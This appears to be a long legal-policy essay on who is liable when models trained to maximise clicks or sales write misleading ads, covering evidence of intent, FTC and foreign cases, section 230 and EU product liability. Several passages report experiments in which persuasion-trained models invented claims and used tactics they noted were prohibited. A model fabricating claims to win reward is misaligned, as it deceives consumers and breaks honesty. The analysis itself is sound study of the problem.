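A reward log records the texts a model wrote during training and the scores they received. Suppose the lender's log shows that "guaranteed" appeared in 1 per cent of messages in the first week of training and 40 per cent in the last. An investigator could also see that messages with the word drew clicks from 6 per cent of readers, compared with 4 per cent for the rest. But unlike Credit Karma's staff, who compared two phrases and wrote down why one worked better, the lender's staff may never have opened the log.

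The log is also weaker statistical evidence than an A/B test, because the model may have used "guaranteed" mainly with customers who were likely to click anyway. If the lender kept its reward model, an investigator could use it to score pairs of messages that differ only in that word. The investigator would need many pairs, because reward models make rough predictions, as AdLlama's did.

Neither record shows whether approval was guaranteed, so the investigator would add the lender's record of refusals. Together these records could well satisfy the objective tests in the table. They would not prove actual knowledge unless someone had noticed the pattern, such as an engineer who read samples of the messages or a manager who handled complaints.

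If test results count as evidence of knowledge, a company has a reason to avoid tests that could reveal deception. It has to keep measuring clicks, because the training depends on them, but it can decline to ask customers what they believed, delete old logs, or keep complaints away from its engineers.

Existing rules reduce the benefit a company gets from not checking whether its claims are true. A lender that makes a claim that depends on its approval rate, without ever checking that rate, has broken the substantiation rule even if nobody there knew the claim was false. Courts also treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge when they decide whether a manager must pay. The final order requires Credit Karma to keep for five years any A/B tests, copy tests and surveys about its credit offers, but it doesn't require the company to run any.

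According to Galli's *Commercial manipulation in the time of AI*, a US Senate bill called the DETOUR Act would have made large platforms disclose experiments meant to increase engagement or purchases, and have an independent board approve them in advance. But a platform could have disclosed every experiment without measuring whether the experiments misled anyone. Regulators could encourage that measurement by reducing penalties for companies that test for deception and promptly correct what they find.

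### Does automation make deception harder to prove?

Willis argues that automation can protect deceptive companies even where the law does not require intent. Plaintiffs often rely on testimony or business records showing that someone meant to mislead customers, which is powerful evidence that the practice was deceptive. Courts have long recognised that intent is hard to prove, and when a system optimised for profit designs the message, there may be no one who meant to mislead and no record of such intent. Willis also thinks the number of messages would make testing even a representative sample impractical.

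Willis also claims that systems optimised only for profit will inevitably deceive when deception is profitable. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, because persuasion training increased false claims in most of them but not all.

She proposes two changes that courts could make without new legislation. When customers bought something under a false belief about an important fact, courts could presume that the business caused the belief unless the business proved otherwise. Or they could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whatever caused it. Either change would let a regulator study customers instead of thousands of messages. It might survey 1,000 of the lender's applicants and find that 450 had believed approval was certain.

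The presumption seems workable if the regulator has a comparison group. If 150 of 1,000 applicants at a lender that promised nothing believed the same thing, the first lender's messages would plausibly account for the other 300. The broader proposal is harder to defend because, under it, a pharmacy that describes vitamin C accurately would be acting unfairly if it sold the tablets to people whose grandparents had told them it cures colds.

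An Australian case suggests that Willis may be too pessimistic, at least about simpler systems. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia considered a website that compared hotel prices. Trivago's television ads said the site made it easy "to find the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the site listed offers from several booking sites and highlighted one in large green type. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee each time a user clicked their offer.

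An algorithm chose which offer Trivago's site highlighted. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the country's consumer law, alleged that the choice depended mainly on the fee, while Trivago argued that the hotel price mattered more. Both sides called computer science experts. According to a case summary by the law firm Sprintlaw, the experts disagreed about how the algorithm worked but agreed that it highlighted a more expensive offer over a cheaper alternative in about 66 per cent of listings.

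The court found that Trivago had misled consumers. Trivago's algorithm gave significant weight to which booking site paid the highest fee, according to the ACCC's *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*. Trivago lost its appeal and had to pay A$44.7 million, as the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties* reports.

The ACCC could compare what Trivago promised with what its algorithm produced, so it did not need to find an employee who had set out to promote expensive rooms. Prices make this comparison unusually easy because a program can check every listing. To make the same comparison for a sales model, experts would have to run it on products with known features and find out how people interpret its answers.

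### Replacing intent or finding it in the company

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to handle programs that lack intentions. A court could treat a program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, much as tort law treats people as intending results they know are substantially certain. Or it could require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and use the program, even where a human speaker would be liable only for knowing or reckless statements. In their view, nobody should be able to lighten their duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Some statutes now bar the defence that an AI system acted on its own.

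Ayres and Balkin argue that the usual reasons for requiring intent don't apply to programs. The law protects some careless speech because people who fear liability may say nothing. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court therefore required proof that a man accused of making online threats had some awareness of how threatening his messages were. A program does not fear liability. The companies that use it might, but that matters little for advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

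They apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, and compare a model that defames people to a product with a defective design. For persuasion training, the equivalent question would be whether a reasonable developer would have rewarded clicks without checking accuracy. Recent experiments make it foreseeable that a model trained this way may invent claims. A lender that trained a model on clicks and never checked its accuracy would probably fail the test.

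Treating a program as if it had intentions works less well for some of the claims in the table. Under the Lanham Act, courts may presume that an ad misled people because the advertiser tried to mislead them. That reasoning is circular if the court inferred the attempt from the ad's likely effects. In criminal law, Samuel Buell, whose work Klass discusses, argues that prosecutors and courts look for signs that the defendant was conscious of doing wrong because fraud statutes are so broad. This gives people fair warning of what they can go to prison for. An engineer convicted for a model's foreseeable output would not have had that warning.

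Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, keeps the requirement of intent but looks for it in a company's systems, policies and practices, which she argues reveal what the company intends. Her example is a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. The first batch may be a mistake, but a cook who keeps serving pancakes to customers evidently means to make them.

Bant developed this theory partly in response to companies' excuses. At an Australian royal commission on banking, executives blamed "systems errors" when automated systems had charged customers for services they never received. This excuse works better when courts look only for a guilty individual, because a program can't be guilty and its operators can say they didn't know about the problem.

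The High Court of Australia considered similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college had removed safeguards from its enrolment process, which increased its revenue by bringing in students who were unsuited to its courses or did not realise they had enrolled. The college lost, and Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. A summary by the law firm Sparke Helmore, *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems*, concludes that courts can infer a company's intentions from its systems. But Bant acknowledges in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that her theory was only partly endorsed. The case also concerned unconscionable conduct, not misleading advertising.

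On Bant's approach, a company's reward and the safeguards it left out are both evidence of what it wanted. Suppose the lender at first penalised the word "guaranteed", saw clicks fall by a tenth, and removed the penalty. It could hardly call the later messages an accident, even though no employee wrote them. If the lender had never thought about the problem, the evidence of intent would be weak at first but grow stronger with each month it ignored complaints.

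Whether a court finds intent to deceive depends largely on how it describes the system. Aiming to increase sales doesn't show that intent, since every advertiser does it. But a court could find that the lender set out to increase applications with whatever wording worked and did not care whether it was true. That is close to recklessness, which is enough for the tort of deceit. This would be a fair finding if the lender had its own approval rates and chose not to compare them with the model's claims.

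### Asking the model what it knew

A court could also look for intent in the model itself. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies. For a misleading claim, an obvious check is whether the model can identify the claim as false.

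Wei and colleagues tried this with the models they had trained as Old Bailey prosecutors. They saved each model at the beginning, middle and end of training, and collected 100 fabricated claims from each version. They then asked every version whether the claims were true, given the evidence in the case. Sometimes they asked outside the trial. At other times they replayed the conversation up to just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully. One claim came from an 1804 murder trial that followed rumours of a ghost in Hammersmith. The prosecutor had said that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

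Fabrications from later in training were easier to identify, which suggests they had become more blatant. Yet when Wei and colleagues gave different versions of a model the same fabrications, the later versions accepted more of them as true. The models also made more mistakes when they answered in the role of prosecutor.

A court that relied on such answers could reach opposite conclusions about the same sentence, depending on which version of the model it asked and whether it asked during the sales conversation. It would also favour companies whose heavily trained models had invented more, because the training that increased fabrication also made the models worse at recognising it.

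Being able to recognise false claims did not stop the models from making them. Wei and colleagues trained some models to identify fabricated evidence almost perfectly, but these models still used about as many misaligned tactics per game as models without the extra training. In other runs, the prompt listed the prohibited tactics, and the models noted in their written reasoning that these tactics were prohibited but used them anyway. Such a note from an employee would be strong evidence of intent. It is weaker evidence from a model, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it produced its answer.

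Questioning the model that wrote a particular message is also difficult in practice, because an investigator needs the exact version in use that day and the conversation that came before the message. A company that retrains its model every week would have to save 52 versions a year and might need to keep each for several years, since a case may take that long to reach court.

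## Who is liable: seller, platform or model developer?

A misleading ad may pass through several companies before anyone reads it, and the law treats each of them differently. Suppose the seller of the Larkfield 200, the fictional air purifier, uses a writing tool on a social media platform, and a developer trained the model behind the tool on clicks. The tool has the seller's old ads but no fact sheet. It suggests "Removes 99% of pollen and cooking smells", the seller accepts this after a glance, and the platform shows the ad to 400,000 people. The claim about smells is false because the purifier has no carbon filter.

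One company can hold several of these roles. With AdLlama, Meta trained the model, offers the tool and delivers the ads, while the advertiser chooses the text.

### The seller answers for its ads

The seller is the easiest company to hold liable, because it remains responsible for its advertising no matter who wrote it. Richard Eisert, an advertising lawyer, says that brands likewise remain responsible for marketing they hand to outside networks.

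A Canadian tribunal applied this idea to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and then claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website stated that the fare could not be claimed after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this argument remarkable because it treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

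The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. Moffatt also had to prove negligence, but the FTC would not have to prove it against the Larkfield's seller.

The problems with holding only the seller liable are mostly practical. The seller may be abroad or have no money for refunds. An order against the seller would also leave the model unchanged, so the tool could keep generating the same false claim for thousands of other shops. The seller's approval may also be a weak check, since Google already offers advertisers a setting that lets its system write and run headlines without their approving each one.

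### Is a writing tool an advertising agency?

The FTC also holds an advertising agency liable for a client's misleading ad if the agency helped prepare the ad and knew or should have known that it was misleading. In 2014 the FTC settled with Nissan and its agency TBWA over a commercial in which a pickup truck appeared to push a stranded dune buggy up a steep sandhill. In fact, cables had pulled both vehicles up. An agency that films a scene this way would struggle to claim that the client misled it.

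In its older decisions, the FTC expected more care from an advertising agency that contributed more to a campaign. It considered who wrote the text, researched public attitudes and chose the audience. It also tells agencies to check a client's evidence themselves rather than rely on the client's assurance. The table compares a human agency with the tool that wrote the Larkfield ad.

| What bears on liability | Human agency | The platform's writing tool |
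|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | Copywriters draft it | The model drafts it |
| Research on what appeals to people | Surveys and focus groups | Clicks on millions of earlier ads |
| Choice of audience | The agency often plans it | The platform's delivery system selects it |
| Checking the facts | The agency asks for the client's evidence | The tool may have no evidence to check |
| Knowledge of the particular ad | Someone at the agency has read it | Perhaps nobody at the platform has |

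On the first three points, the platform plays a larger part than many human agencies do. A copywriter who made up a claim about cooking smells without asking the client whether it was true would also fail the "should have known" test. A client's approval of an ad doesn't excuse a human agency, which weakens any defense by the platform that the seller had the final say.

The platform's better defence is that it did not know about the particular ad. A platform may know that 2 per cent of its tool's suggestions contain an invented claim without knowing which ones. In a similar trademark case, *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court held that knowing some sellers offered counterfeit jewellery was not enough to make eBay liable. eBay had to know, or have reason to know, of particular listings.

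That defence is weaker when a platform could easily find the faulty ads. Baidu's INTERACTOR already compares each ad with the page it leads to. If the Larkfield's product page mentions no carbon filter, an automated check could flag the claim about smells before the ad ran. A platform that chose not to run such a check would have trouble showing that it could not have known.

The FTC does not appear to have applied the agency rule to an automated writing tool. The comparison works well for a platform that trains the model, offers the tool and delivers the result. A developer that licenses a model to a platform and never sees an ad is a poor fit, and the closer precedents for it concern makers of tools.

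### Rytr and the makers of tools

A company can violate Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive the public. Lawyers call this "means and instrumentalities" liability. The FTC applied it to generated text in a case against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing service included a tool that wrote customer reviews.

The FTC published its complaint against Rytr in September 2024. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the complaint alleged that Rytr's tool produced genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. In its announcement at the time, the FTC added that the reviews contained specific details unrelated to the user's input, which would almost certainly be false for whoever posted them. The agency concluded that the tool's likely only use was to create fake reviews, and it alleged both deception and unfairness.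 Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC's outgoing majority, with two commissioners dissenting, approved an order that banned the company from offering any service for generating reviews.

One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, then became chairman. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and in December the agency withdrew the ban, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* sets out the situations in which courts and the agency have accepted means-and-instrumentalities liability:

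- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on their customers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

The FTC now found that its own complaint had described none of these. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself created deceptive marketing material, or that anyone had published a false review. The tool had an honest use, since a real customer could ask for a first draft and edit it. Heavy use by some subscribers did not show that Rytr knew they were deceiving anyone. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that makers of pencils, printers and billboards would be just as liable under the majority's theory. The agency also found that the unfairness claim failed because the complaint had shown no likely injury and had not accounted for the tool's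 benefits.

The FTC had Rytr's usage records but did not connect them with any review that a shopper might have read, which was a real gap in its case. Ferguson's comparison of the tool to a pencil is less convincing, because a pencil does not add details that its user never supplied. If Rytr's tool did add such details, as the FTC first alleged, the false part of the review came from Rytr's product.

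Both points matter for the Larkfield. The platform supplied marketing copy to a seller, the false claim came from the platform's model, and the seller used it on customers. That resembles the first situation in the list more closely than Rytr's case did. Publication would not be hard to prove, because the platform delivered the ad and counted its viewers. The developer is less directly involved. The FTC would probably need to show that the developer had reason to know what its model would do, for instance from tests in which training on clicks had increased false claims. Even then, the developer could answer that its customers are honest shops that had no plan to deceive anyone before the model supplied a false sentence.

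The 2025 order is the agency's current reading of the law, not a court precedent, and a later commission could return to the 2024 view. The order lists theories that courts have "at least" recognised, which leaves room for others.

### An abandoned rule for impersonation scams

The FTC also tried to write toolmakers' liability into a rule. In 2022 it proposed to ban the impersonation of governments and businesses, and to hold liable anyone who supplied the means for it. Some commenters objected that without a knowledge requirement, this could impose strict liability on innocent suppliers, as Legal Dive reported. The agency left out the supplier provision when it finished the rule in early 2024, but the same day it proposed a narrower version that would have covered firms that knew or had reason to know that scammers would use their goods or services for impersonation. The FTC's example in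 its announcement was "an AI platform that creates images, video, or text".

The FTC argued that the proposal would not change what was legal, since Section 5 already covered supplying the means of deception. But it would have changed the remedy, because the agency can seek money in federal court more easily when a company breaks a rule.

The FTC's December 2024 notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, records the objections. The industry groups Consumer Technology Association and TechNet asked whether companies would have to police the misuse of their products and whether the rule would discourage new ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to liability for what a company merely had reason to know. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that the legal test requires a supplier to have passed on a false statement itself, and that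 none of the reports the FTC had collected identified a supplier that had. The FTC did not answer these objections. It decided not to proceed with the provision "at this time", the same month it approved the order against Rytr.

Ad tools trained on clicks would meet the Abundance Institute's test more often than most products, because the tool passes a false statement to the seller. The objection about policing is stronger for a developer of general-purpose models, whose customers may use them for anything from tax advice to poetry.

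### Section 230 and text the platform's model wrote

Platforms have a further defence in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The law normally protects a platform that displays a misleading ad that the seller wrote, and it has no general exception for civil cases brought by the FTC.

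Section 230 is a doubtful defence for text that a platform's own model wrote. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a platform and a seller can both be providers of the same ad. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Gorsuch also suggested that generated text would fall outside it at the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the Court decided the case without interpreting section 230.

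Courts usually ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court refused protection to a flat-sharing site that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched people on the answers. The site was still protected for what users wrote in an open text box.

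Under this test, the platform's liability depends on who introduced the false claim. If the Larkfield's seller typed "gets rid of cooking smells" and the tool only polished the grammar, the platform has a good defence. If the tool added that claim, the platform contributed exactly what made the ad unlawful. The case is harder if the seller wrote "fresh air at home" and the tool made it more specific. To prove which of these happened, the platform would need to keep drafts as well as final ads.

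Some courts have already questioned whether section 230 protects advertising systems. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued Meta over scam ads that used his image. In 2024 a federal judge in California declined to dismiss the case under section 230, because the parties disputed whether Meta's ad tools were neutral or had contributed to the content of the ads. The same year, a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that a platform's recommendations were its own speech. If other courts follow that decision, platforms could also lose protection when they choose which users see an ad.

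A platform that loses section 230 protection is liable only if someone proves a violation, as happened in *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016). LeadClick ran a network of marketers who promoted weight-loss products through fake news sites, and its staff sometimes told the marketers what to change on the sites. A federal appeals court held that a company is liable for deception if it knows of the deception and either takes part in it directly or has the authority to control the deceptive content. LeadClick had to give up $11.9 million. A platform that writes ads and can block any of them clearly has that authority, so the dispute would again be about whether it knew of the deception.

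The EU has a similar exemption for hosts, but with more conditions. A host loses protection if it knows of illegal content and fails to remove it quickly. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU Court of Justice held that a marketplace also loses protection if it plays an active role, for example by "optimising the presentation" of sellers' offers. Rewriting an ad to win more clicks fits that description.

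### The FTC turns to ad optimisation

On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering whether to update its impersonation rule to address platforms' role in promoting scams. According to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026), it was also considering other action against "ad-optimization practices" but proposed no specific wording. In the notice, as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the FTC blames search engines, social media and marketplaces that "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether or not those parties are legitimate. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* also quotes the agency's objection in the notice that such companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". Comments are due by 30 November 2026, according to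 PolicyRisk, a website that tracks federal rules.

Suppose advertisers pay a platform $1 per click, and that 2 per cent of viewers click an honest ad while 5 per cent click a fake notice of a tax refund. The platform earns $20 for every thousand showings of the honest ad and $50 for every thousand showings of the fake notice. A system that optimises for revenue will show the fake notice more often unless something else in the system penalises it.

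The FTC withdrew the Rytr order but is now considering a rule for companies that help others advertise. Ferguson's position may be consistent, because Rytr sold drafts and may never have learned how they were used, whereas a platform sees every ad and earns money from each click. In August 2026, Ferguson warned that social media companies could face lawsuits and civil penalties if they were "burying their head in the sand" about fraudulent advertisers (Miller, 2026). Payment companies already face similar pressure. Christopher Mufarrige (2026), who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described cases against firms that help dishonest merchants take customers' money.

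A new rule might not affect the Larkfield, because its seller does not impersonate anyone. But the rule would be an important precedent if it regulated how platforms choose ads as well as what the ads contain. The same approach could extend to a tool that chooses wording based on how many clicks it gets.

A Senate bill, S. 3774, would cover more kinds of ad. According to Congress Docket's summary, it would prohibit a platform from displaying a fraudulent or deceptive commercial ad if the platform accepted payment for the ad and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Those steps include verifying advertisers' identities and running systems to detect fraud. Verifying identity would not have helped with the Larkfield, because the seller was genuine and the platform's own tool generated the false claim. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

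### Utah and California bar one excuse

Some states have ruled out the argument that Air Canada tried. Since May 2024, a company accused of breaking Utah's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in a civil suit that the system caused the harm autonomously.

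California's AB 316 covers more parties, since it names those who develop or modify a model as well as those who use it. A platform that trained a licensed model on clicks has modified it. Neither law creates a new legal claim, and plaintiffs must still prove knowledge or negligence where a claim requires it. AB 316 also lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that another person or company was at fault. In a California court, the developer in the Larkfield case could not use the defense that the model acted autonomously, but it could argue that the seller should have read the ad.

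### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless, and a court can order it to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one once the claimant shows that it is likely. That would help a claimant who has to explain what happened inside a trained model.

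The directive covers only certain losses, however. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property and for the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional use. They cannot claim for damage to the defective product itself or for purely financial loss. Most losses from misleading ads are purely financial. For example, a customer who paid for a Larkfield that does not remove smells has lost only money, so the directive offers no remedy, although consumer sales law may.

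An ad can also lead to injury. Suppose the model had written that the purifier makes it safe to run a gas heater with the windows closed, and a reader suffered carbon monoxide poisoning. The reader could sue the purifier's manufacturer, because the way a company presents a product affects how safe people are entitled to expect it to be. A claim against the model's developer is less certain. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), a case under the old directive, a reader suffered a severe reaction after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours to relieve pain. The EU Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

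A developer could argue that its model's sentences, like a newspaper's, are just information. The reader could answer that the defect lies in software trained to produce whatever text attracts clicks, and that a newspaper contains no comparable mechanism. Courts will have to choose between these descriptions. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

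### The seller, or whoever set the reward?

The best argument for leaving liability with the seller is that the seller knows the product (here, that the Larkfield has no carbon filter), can reject the text, and keeps the money from the sale. If the platform paid for every mistake, sellers would have less reason to read what they publish, and honest users of the tool would pay higher prices because of careless ones.

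The best argument for extending liability to the company that set the reward is that it knows what the training does. It chose to reward clicks, and it can see results across all sellers, while each shop sees only its own few ads. It can also check whether training increased false claims, as it did in the Old Bailey experiment. A shop that receives the model cannot discover this from a list of suggestions, and it cannot change the reward.

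The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a tool writes a million ads a year and 2 per cent, or 20,000, contain an invented claim. The platform could compare every ad with the seller's page for one cent each. If this caught 80 per cent of the invented claims, it would cost about 63 cents per claim caught. If sellers spent a minute checking each ad, at $20 an hour, they might catch 90 per cent, at about $18.50 per claim caught. On these figures the platform should check first. The 4,000 false claims it missed would mostly concern facts missing from the page, which only the sellers know.

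Contracts could in theory produce the same division of labour without a change in the law, since sellers could demand a promise of accuracy from the platform. A large retailer might get one, but a shop that spends $200 a month on ads has to accept the platform's standard terms, which usually make the advertiser responsible for everything it runs.

This favours keeping the seller fully liable to customers and regulators. It also favours making the company that set the reward liable if it should have known that its training increased false claims and did not take reasonable steps to catch them. That is close to the rule for advertising agencies, so it would change the law less than strict liability would. It also answers much of the industry's objection to policing misuse, because the company would be liable only for falsehoods its tool introduces, not for those its customers supply. A developer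 that publishes a general-purpose model and never trains it on clicks or sales would not normally be liable. A shop that downloads that model and trains it on its own sales has set the reward itself, and could not pass the blame to anyone else.

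## What does the enforcement record show?

Most cases that regulators describe as AI enforcement concern companies' claims about their AI products, and very few concern text that an AI system wrote. No US regulator appears to have penalised a company for training a model on clicks or sales. The same seems true of regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia, but this is less certain because national authorities publish many decisions only in their own languages.

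### What the AI cases attacked

Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98.3 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that internal tests had put the program's accuracy at 53.2 per cent on non-academic writing, little better than chance (Mufarrige, 2026, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*). The developer had trained the underlying model mainly on academic text, although Workado said the training data came from a much wider range of sources. The FTC used facts about the model's training as evidence, but only to show that Workado had misdescribed its product.

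Three other cases followed the same pattern. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" and paid $193,000, according to the website State of AI. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software was free of bias. Evolv sold security scanners to schools, and the FTC alleged that it had exaggerated how well they detected weapons.

In other cases, the supposed AI did much less than the seller claimed. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms told local businesses that a service called "Active Listening" used AI to find likely customers from conversations picked up by phones and smart speakers. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the firms would probably have faced worse trouble if their claims had been true, because secretly recording people at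 home could be an unfair practice and a crime. The online-course company Growth Cave claimed that its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running a course. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the FTC as saying that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand.

| What the FTC attacked | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about how well an AI product works | DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado | $193,000 from DoNotPay; the other orders mainly restrict future claims |
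| Services that did far less than the seller claimed | Cox Media Group and two partners, Growth Cave | $930,000 in the Cox case |
| Promises of income from AI | Air AI, FBA Machine | Judgments of $18 million and $15.7 million, the second partly suspended |
| A tool that could write false reviews | Rytr | The FTC set the order aside in 2025 |
| Training a model on clicks or sales | None known | None |

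The Air AI case shows how narrow this enforcement has been. The company sold a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. Such a persuasive agent could mislead the people it talks to. But *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case about what Air AI told the businesses that bought its product, including promises about earnings and refunds. DiResta, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, calls the FTC's policy a "dual approach" of pursuing false claims about AI while avoiding restrictions on the technology.

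Some critics of the FTC would limit it to cases like these. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, accept that the agency should act against false claims about "verifiable product performance", but consider policing the truth of a model's answers a categorically different task. Their objection hardly applies to a model that writes advertisements, because whether an air purifier removes smells is a question of product performance, whoever wrote the claim.

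### The nearest cases to persuasion training

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 have come closest to challenging a training objective, because they object to how agreeable the company made ChatGPT. No court has ruled on that argument yet. The FTC has not yet issued a rule following its September notice on ad optimisation. Australia's case against Trivago ended in a large penalty for what an algorithm produced, but that algorithm ranked hotel offers and did not write text.

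In 2025 Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could invent information. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. It did not penalise any particular false answer or question how DeepSeek had trained the model.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that trained models aren't writing deceptive ads. Regulators learn about many false ads from complaints, and a customer who complains about a fake discount rarely knows whether a person or a model wrote the ad. Some of the FTC's ordinary advertising cases may involve machine-written text that nobody identified. The agency has little reason to find out, because it can prove deception from the ad alone.

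### What companies pay

FTC settlements vary widely in size. In July 2026 the agency was returning $672,000 to 9,419 people misled by Trend Deploy's marketing, or about $71 each, according to Newsroom America. Larger companies often settle for tens of millions. Chegg agreed to pay $7.5 million, Match $14 million, the landlord Greystar $24 million and Instacart $60 million. Walmart agreed to a $100 million judgment in February 2026 over what it had told delivery drivers about their pay, and SHEIN agreed in November to pay the same amount to settle claims about shipping promises, reviews and supply chains, as Newsroom America reported.

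Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement over unwanted Prime subscriptions was 25 times as large as either of these. It consisted of $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty. The total was only about a day and a half of the company's 2024 sales of $638 billion.

The Prime case is a poor guide to what a company would pay for a false advertisement. The FTC brought it partly under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on online subscriptions that lets the agency seek both refunds and penalties in federal court. The FTC also used this law against Match, Chegg and the cash-advance app Cleo AI. Most false claims about what a product does break only the general ban in Section 5, which carries no fine for a first violation.

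For about forty years, the FTC could obtain refunds in those cases simply by asking a federal court to order them under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender that had been ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency acknowledges that it had relied on this section for the overwhelming majority of refunds in its fraud cases, and asks Congress to restore the power.

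Without it, the agency often has to win two cases. DLA Piper (2026) explains that if Cox had refused to settle, the FTC would have needed a final order from an administrative proceeding and then a second case in federal court. It would also have had to meet the knowledge test for refunds. A company can use the delay and the extra burden of proof to negotiate a lower payment. The FTC can avoid some of this by suing alongside a state. Under a 2026 settlement that the FTC and Maryland's attorney general reached with the car dealer Lindsay, more than $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds.

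The announced figure can also exceed what the company pays. Courts often suspend part of a judgment because the defendant cannot afford it, as in the FBA Machine case. For a small seller with few assets, the threat of a $15 million judgment may therefore be much weaker than it looks.

### Consent orders and penalty notices

Most of these cases ended in consent orders, which are settlements with the force of law. The company accepts restrictions, usually without admitting wrongdoing. In an administrative case, the FTC publishes the agreement for comment before making it final. The Cox orders drew two comments, according to *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (Rijo, 2026). Those orders last 20 years, and the maximum civil penalty for each breach was $53,088 in 2025.

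A consent order binds the company that signs it but is weak precedent for everyone else. No judge decides whether the FTC's evidence was good or its legal theory correct, and a company may settle a doubtful case because fighting it would cost more. The FTC can also reverse its position, as it did with Rytr. Lawyers study consent orders closely to learn what the FTC currently objects to, but a court hearing a case about persuasion training would owe those orders little deference.

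The FTC also can't use a consent order as the basis for seeking civil penalties from other companies. Under Section 5(m)(1)(B) of the FTC Act, the agency can seek penalties from a company for conduct it had already condemned in a case against someone else, but only if that case ended in a litigated order and the company had actual knowledge that the conduct was unlawful.

To establish that knowledge, the FTC sends companies a notice of penalty offences, which summarises the earlier decisions. It sent notices about fake reviews and misleading endorsements to more than 700 companies in 2021. In April 2023 it warned about 670 companies that market health products and other goods, again by notice, not to make objective claims without evidence.

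These notices could work well against companies that train models to persuade. The FTC cannot send a notice about training a model on clicks, because it has no litigated decision on that practice, but the 2023 notice already covers unsupported claims however a company produces them. The agency would still have to show that the company knew the conduct was unlawful, and the company might answer that it knew the rule but did not know its model was breaking it. A court could reject that answer more easily if the company had received a notice and then let a model publish unchecked claims.

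### Direct fines in the United Kingdom

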